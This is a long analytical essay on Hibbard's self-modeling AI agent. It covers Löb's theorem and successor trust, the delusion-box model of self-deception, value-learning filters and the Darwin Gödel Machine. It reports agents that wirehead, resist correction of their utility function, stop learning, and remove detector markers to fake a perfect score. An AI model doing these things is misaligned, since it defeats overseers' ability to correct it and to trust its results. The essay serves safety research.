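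Critch's theorem does not refute Hibbard, because it applies to theories that include arithmetic on all the natural numbers and prove one general rule for every k. An agent with a fixed limit needs only one case of that rule. Results about this case partly favor Hibbard. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) considers the statement that no proof of length n in a theory T leads to a contradiction. Harvey Friedman had shown that the length of T's shortest proof of this statement must grow at least as fast as some small power of n. Pudlák showed that for many theories, including Peano arithmetic and ZFC, it grows no faster than a polynomial in n. These theories can therefore prove their own consistency up to any given proof length.

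This is nearly all the trust an agent needs for claims that a short calculation could refute. If its successor proved a false claim of this kind, adding the calculation to that proof would give a proof of a contradiction that is only slightly longer.

A consistency proof must be longer if it is to cover longer proofs. For one type of proof system and theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák shows that the length needed to cover proofs of up to n characters has a lower bound proportional to n/(log n)² and an upper bound proportional to n. Leaving out constant factors, an agent could cover proofs of up to a billion characters with a proof of at most about a billion characters, which is feasible. But covering proofs of up to 10¹²⁰ characters would take a proof of at least about 10¹¹⁵ characters. The size of the universe is therefore a poor limit to use, and designers would do better to set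 a much lower one.

A low limit causes a different problem if the successor has to approve successors of its own. This is my inference from the bounds, not a published result. Suppose a consistency proof is ten times as long as the proofs it covers. An agent that accepts proofs of up to 10¹² characters can then approve only a successor that accepts proofs of up to 10¹¹, and the limit falls to a single character after twelve rewrites. The known lower bound leaves open whether the limit has to shrink at all.

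Trusting a successor that uses a stronger theory may require much longer proofs. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves the consistency of S, then the shortest proofs in S that T has no contradiction of length up to n grow faster than any polynomial in n. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) describes the conjecture for the case where T is S plus the statement that S is consistent. Proving it would be extremely difficult, because it would also prove P ≠ NP. But Pavel Hrubeš found that certain weaker true statements, which S cannot prove, can be added to S while the consistency proofs stay polynomial in length.

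### A longer ladder

A finite universe may help most with the ladder of weakening theories. Neither Hibbard nor Fallenstein and Soares draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from their premises. If an agent will rewrite itself at most N times, it can start with T_N and never run out of levels. One rewrite per second for thirty years uses fewer than a billion levels. The higher levels need no extra assumptions, because Fallenstein and Soares derive the consistency of every theory on the ladder from ZFC and one additional standard axiom about very large sets.

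This solution is clumsy because the designers have to choose N in advance. Even an agent that stays the same would use up a level at every time step, because Fallenstein and Soares treat staying the same as a rewrite into an identical agent. But these problems are much smaller than being unable to approve any successor, and Fallenstein's infinite sequence avoids them for the claims it covers.

A final time step would also end the procrastination paradox, because an agent at the last step cannot leave pressing the button to a successor. The agent might still wait a trillion years, so the designers would need to give it a deadline or a reason to press the button sooner.

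Other researchers have changed the logic instead. Weaver added the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. His system proves that all its theorems are assertible, but it avoids Löb's theorem by having no general rule that assertible statements are true. If the underlying theory is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible, so designers who trust that theory could let a machine act on assertible statements. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs but do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in the paper's logic. This logic is better suited to an agent that weighs evidence than to one that checks formal proofs, because provability in Peano arithmetic satisfies the conditions for Löb's theorem.

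### Proof or probability

Hibbard had a more basic objection, which would apply even if the logic worked perfectly. In the book, he writes that "logical certainty is an illusion" for an agent in the physical world. To prove anything about its environment, the agent has to assume prior probabilities for what it will observe and that its memory is reliable, although radiation or an adversary could corrupt that memory. Hibbard concluded that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations, and he noted that AI had made its recent progress by moving from logic to statistical learning.

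The two sides agree about much of this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft left the problem open for agents that use probabilities and for agents with limited resources, and Fallenstein and Soares called their own reliance on formal logic unrealistic. They claimed that an agent would want very high confidence in certain properties of a successor's code, and that logic is a natural tool for getting it.

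I think they have the better argument on this narrower point. Suppose an agent tests a new version 1,000 times and sees no failures. A version that fails 0.3% of the time would pass that test about one time in twenty. If every version had that failure rate and each had to work once, the chance that 1,000 versions in a row would all work would also be about one in twenty. A proof about the code can remove some of these risks, but not hardware faults or errors in the agent's model of the world. Hibbard was also right that such a proof does not establish that the successor will do good in the world.

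Research on trust in successors has since moved toward probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for such reasoning. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Like Hibbard's theorem about the ideal agent, this result does not rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same.

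The assumptions are strong. In the main theorem, a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also not underestimate how well its own best choice will turn out, even before it knows what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present their results as sketches and have not yet extended them to agents that are uncertain about what their own calculations will produce.

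They also expect limits for agents that learn. An agent cannot fully learn the value of a permanent change to itself, because it will never have seen all the consequences. This limit applies to Hibbard's self-modeling agent too. Discounting makes it less serious, because distant consequences count for little.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about the agent's estimates. If those estimates are too low by at most ε, no self-modification can look better than the alternatives by more than ε. The agent can become fully stable only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible self-modifications together as the agent learns.

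A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about this research program, thinks work on the Löbian obstacle is important for AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but that it adds a lot of difficulty. For less ambitious aims, the commenter would prefer research on systems that become very capable while part of their learning algorithm stays fixed, which might make good behavior easier to prove. Such a system could never improve the fixed part, whereas Hibbard wanted an agent that could evaluate any change to itself.

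## Does the agent stay safe as it improves itself?

An agent that can better estimate what extra resources are worth has more reason to take them, including from people. Hibbard says little about this danger in his 2014 paper. He recommends a model-based utility function so that the agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. He also warns that a utility function computed from an approximate model may produce behavior that violates what the designers intended.

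Hibbard relied on a well-chosen utility function to prevent unintended instrumental actions, and in the book he derived it from human values. If people dislike futures that contain spying and lying, and the agent predicts their judgments accurately, it will avoid those futures. The defense therefore works only if the utility function continues to match what people value as both they and the agent change.

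### Self-delusion

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard had addressed a simpler failure, in which an agent tampers with its own evidence. Ring and Orseau modeled this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a "delusion box", which every observation passes through on its way to the agent. As part of each action, the agent chooses a program d for the box to run. If the environment sends observation o, the agent receives d(o).

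If an agent's utility is a reward in its observations, it can program a box that alters those observations to show a reward of 1 forever. Suppose the agent assigns probability P that such a box exists and expects an average reward of r without using one. Using the box is worth at least P per step, while ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r = 0.5.

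Ring and Orseau argued that agents whose goals are defined by their observations, and agents that try to predict their observations, would also have an incentive to use the delusion box. An agent that seeks new knowledge would not use it consistently, because it learns little from observations it programmed. Self-delusion can also make an agent dangerous to others. If the environment can rewrite the agent's code, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box may behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only a change to its code could end its maximum reward.

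A model-based utility function removes the agent's incentive to feed itself false observations, because it scores the world as the agent's model represents it. In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent gets utility 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves its sensors alone.

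The example makes the result easy to get, because its utility function directly rewards knowing the variable. Hibbard argued more generally that an agent needs accurate estimates of the world to choose well, and that in a world with chance events it has to keep observing. He accepted that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer has this reason to observe. Errors in the model are also dangerous. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself. If utility depends on human judgments, the agent can also cheat by changing the people who judge.

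### Whose judgment counts

Hibbard had made a proposal with this weakness himself. In 2001 he suggested that AI should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces and voices and treat it as a reward. Such an AI might alter people so that they always looked happy. The book's utility function guards against this by taking three separate histories as inputs, u(hₘ, hₓ, h′):

- hₘ is the history from which the agent learns its model of the world, including models of individual people.
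- hₓ sets the time whose people do the judging.
- h′ is the history they judge.

The agent simulates each person using its model of them at the end of hₓ. The simulated person explores a visualization of the world at the end of h′ and rates that world between 0 and 1. The agent then applies a curve to the ratings, so that a gain for a dissatisfied person counts for more than an equal gain for a contented one, and averages the results. People who have died count as 0, so the agent cannot raise the average by killing people who would give low ratings.

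If the judges come from a time before the agent acted, the agent cannot raise its ratings by changing people. But the judges cannot stay the same forever, because their values would become outdated. Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe for AI to run the world by outdated values, and asked whether we would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. His agent therefore scores each past action by the values people held just before that action, and uses a filter to catch actions that raise scores by changing people.

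Let pv(i, n) be the discounted utility that followed action aᵢ, rescaled like the observed values described earlier, as judged by people at time n. For every time n from the action to the present, the agent computes

δ(n) = pv(i, n) − pv(i, i−1)

Both terms cover the same events and use the same environment model, so a positive δ(n) means that people at time n like those events better than people did before the action. Hibbard offers three possible tests. The strictest requires δ(n) ≤ 0 at every time. Another requires the sum of the differences to be at most 0. The third applies the same limit but first multiplies each difference by n − i + 1, which gives later times more weight. If the action passes the chosen test, its observed value is pv(i, i−1); otherwise it is 0.

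Suppose people before an action would rate its outcome 0.4 at every step, and people afterwards rate it 0.7. With γ = 0.5, the rescaled totals are 0.8 and 1.4, so δ = 0.6 throughout. The action fails every test and scores 0 instead of 0.8. The tests can disagree when opinions change over time:

| Ratings of the outcome by people at the next three steps | No rise at any time | No rise in the sum | No rise in the weighted sum |
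|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The weighted test forgives a burst of approval that fades. All three forgive an action that makes people harder to please.

The filter would give an action a score of 0 if it led people to rate the resulting world more highly, whether through education or brain surgery. For example, if education raised their rating from 0.4 to 0.7, the action that educated them would score 0. Hibbard's tests measure only whether ratings rise, so they don't distinguish teaching from manipulation, and they would allow education that makes people more critical. Yet he expected an AI driven by human values to reduce poverty and teach people more, which he thought would bring their values closer together and strengthen the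 AI's resistance to harmful actions.

The filter also does not check what caused a change. If people become more content for reasons unrelated to the agent, every action available to it just before the change can score 0, including doing nothing, so the scores don't help it choose. If people become less content for unrelated reasons, the filter could miss a real manipulation. To fix this, the agent would have to estimate how people's values would have changed without the action, and the equations don't include that estimate.

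### Learning new values while acting on old ones

An agent that expects its values to change has a reason to interfere with the change. Armstrong called this motivated value selection in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). A capable agent that learns values by asking people could influence the answers by asking leading questions, choosing whom to ask or waiting until people are tired.

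In Armstrong's example, an agent is unsure whether baking cakes or causing deaths is good, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will follow the answer. When it judges the outcomes by its present, undecided values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth an average of 1 and the agent does not ask. If it judged each outcome by the values it would have after hearing the answer, asking would be worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and it would ask.

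Even then, an agent that could predict the answer "cake" would expect a utility of only 1 from asking, so it would still prefer the option with an expected utility of 1.5. Armstrong proposed an "indifferent" agent that fully pursues one utility function before an approved change and another afterwards. This agent gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

Hibbard saw this as one case of a wider inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. If an agent's program includes an instruction to update its utility function, but the agent maximizes the present one, it may remove the instruction. His self-modeling agent learns the whole procedure that turns histories into scores, including how its model and utility function change. In his 2015 reply to Fallenstein, Hibbard wrote that this can avoid any such inconsistency. The book makes the weaker claim that the design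 makes the agent less likely to choose to modify its definition.

The weaker claim is safer to make because the scoring rule still judges an action's consequences by the values held just before the action. In Armstrong's example, this rule gives asking an average score of 1 and not asking an average score of 1.5. After many such cases, an agent could learn to avoid asking questions, even though it had correctly learned how its scores are calculated. This follows from the book's equations, although Hibbard did not discuss the case.

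Everitt and colleagues show why no simple choice of values solves the problem. Besides the ignorant agent described earlier, they define a "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to give itself a utility function that always returns 1. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it make this change by typing a command instead of a move. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the function back.

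A "realistic" agent, the kind the safety theorem covers, judges the change by its current utility function. It leaves the bug alone because its later self would play worse chess. Hibbard's agent is closest to this type, since its record includes how it behaved after past changes and its scores use the values it had before those changes. But the theorem requires an optimal starting policy, which Hibbard's agent cannot compute.

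A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If its utility function changes as it learns, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Everitt and colleagues add that it may stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. Hibbard's agent has reason to do all of these things unless its filter or its predictions of human disapproval make them score badly.

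### Three stages and no proof

Hibbard wanted an accurate model in place before the agent could do any harm, so he divided its life into three stages:

1. **Observation.** The agent learns a model of the world but does not act. Many separate surrogate agents supply the actions it learns from. Each surrogate talks to one person and none talk to each other, so no surrogate builds up a model of society.
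2. **Forced experience.** The agent now acts in the world and goes through the forced trials described earlier, which also include random actions.
3. **Free choice.** The agent chooses its own actions, including improvements to itself.

The designers end the first stage when their estimate of the model's errors falls below a preset threshold. Hibbard proved that the observing agent has no reason to report a false model, because it is judged only on how well the model fits a history that is already over. The second stage is riskier because the agent acts before it has learned how damage and upgrades affect it.

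Hibbard also gave the agent no actions that directly rewrite its own program, though it could still build another machine to do so. The agent acquires resources or protects itself only when it predicts that this will raise utility. Hibbard warned that a built-in routine for self-protection might lead the agent to treat people as threats and disable them as a precaution.

None of this extends his earlier theorem, Proposition 8.1, to the self-modeling agent. He listed four assumptions of the proof that the agent breaks, with a partial answer to each:

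| The proof assumes that the agent | The self-modeling agent | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected utility | Can only approximate the maximum | Keep it from acting until the estimated errors are small |
| Evaluates actions by looking ahead with its own policy | Learns their values from its record | Learned values worked well in DeepMind's Atari player |
| Meets the environment only through observations and actions | Runs on hardware that the environment can alter | Spend heavily on defending it |
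| Never acts at random | Sometimes does | It does so only when it predicts a higher value |

The Atari answer is weak here because a game supplies frequent scores and lets the player start again, while an agent may install a particular upgrade only once. The plan to defend the agent's hardware is also a problem, since defenses that keep out an attacker could also keep out designers who have found a mistake.

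Hibbard considered the prospects of proving ethical properties of his design "very low" and suggested estimating the probability of failure and reducing it instead. He counted eight parts in the proposal, from model-based utility to the program's checks on its own hardware, and wrote that a design this complex probably contains errors. He also called it intrusive, because it has to model everyone, and acknowledged that a majority could use it to oppress a minority.

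Hibbard therefore wanted designers to test any such agent in a simulated world first. They would watch the simulation only after it had finished, so the agent could not bribe them to change its world during the run. This is a sensible precaution, but the simulation would come from a learned model of the world, so a test might miss a danger that the model leaves out.

### Systems that test their own improvements

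Researchers have since built systems that improve themselves by testing changes instead of proving them safe. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. The system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those that score well and have produced few new versions. That agent reads its own test logs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

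The original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that requires changes to existing open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also carried over to a newer language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the original agent scored 19.0%.

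Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent at first lowered the score. The system could still build on those versions because it kept them in an archive. Hibbard's agent, by contrast, could give up after the first bad result. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one poor change made later improvements harder.

The system also gamed one of its measures. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for fixing a fault in which the language model made up results from tools it had not run. The program logged special markers when it used a tool, so the detector checked the model's own text for those markers, which showed that the model had faked a result. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, which it had been told not to change, without fixing the fault. Another scored 1.67 without cheating.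 The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that gaming was more common when the code was visible.

This is much like the delusion box, since the agent changed the evidence without fixing the problem. The case supports Hibbard's view that utility should depend on the state of the world rather than on a signal the agent can alter. It does not show that his remedy would have worked, because a model-based score would still need reliable evidence of whether the tools had run.

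Later systems have changed how agents earn credit and how much of themselves they can edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents. This is closer to Hibbard's observed value, which credits an action with what follows it. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping its archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents (2026) makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, and its performance has improved across several domains.

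The Darwin Gödel Machine shares Hibbard's central idea of judging improvements by results, but it builds and tests each new version instead of learning to predict what an upgrade will be worth. Its goal is a benchmark score that people chose, so it does not need to learn human values or keep up with them as they change. Its language model stays fixed, and it runs in an isolated environment with time limits and a record of every change.

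These limits make its failures much easier to recover from. A bad version is only one entry in an archive, whereas Hibbard's agent has a single history and might not be able to undo a bad upgrade. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behavior, but they warned that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-improvement could make misalignment worse with each generation. They suggested giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. Hibbard had a similar aim when he excluded direct changes to the program from his agent's possible actions.
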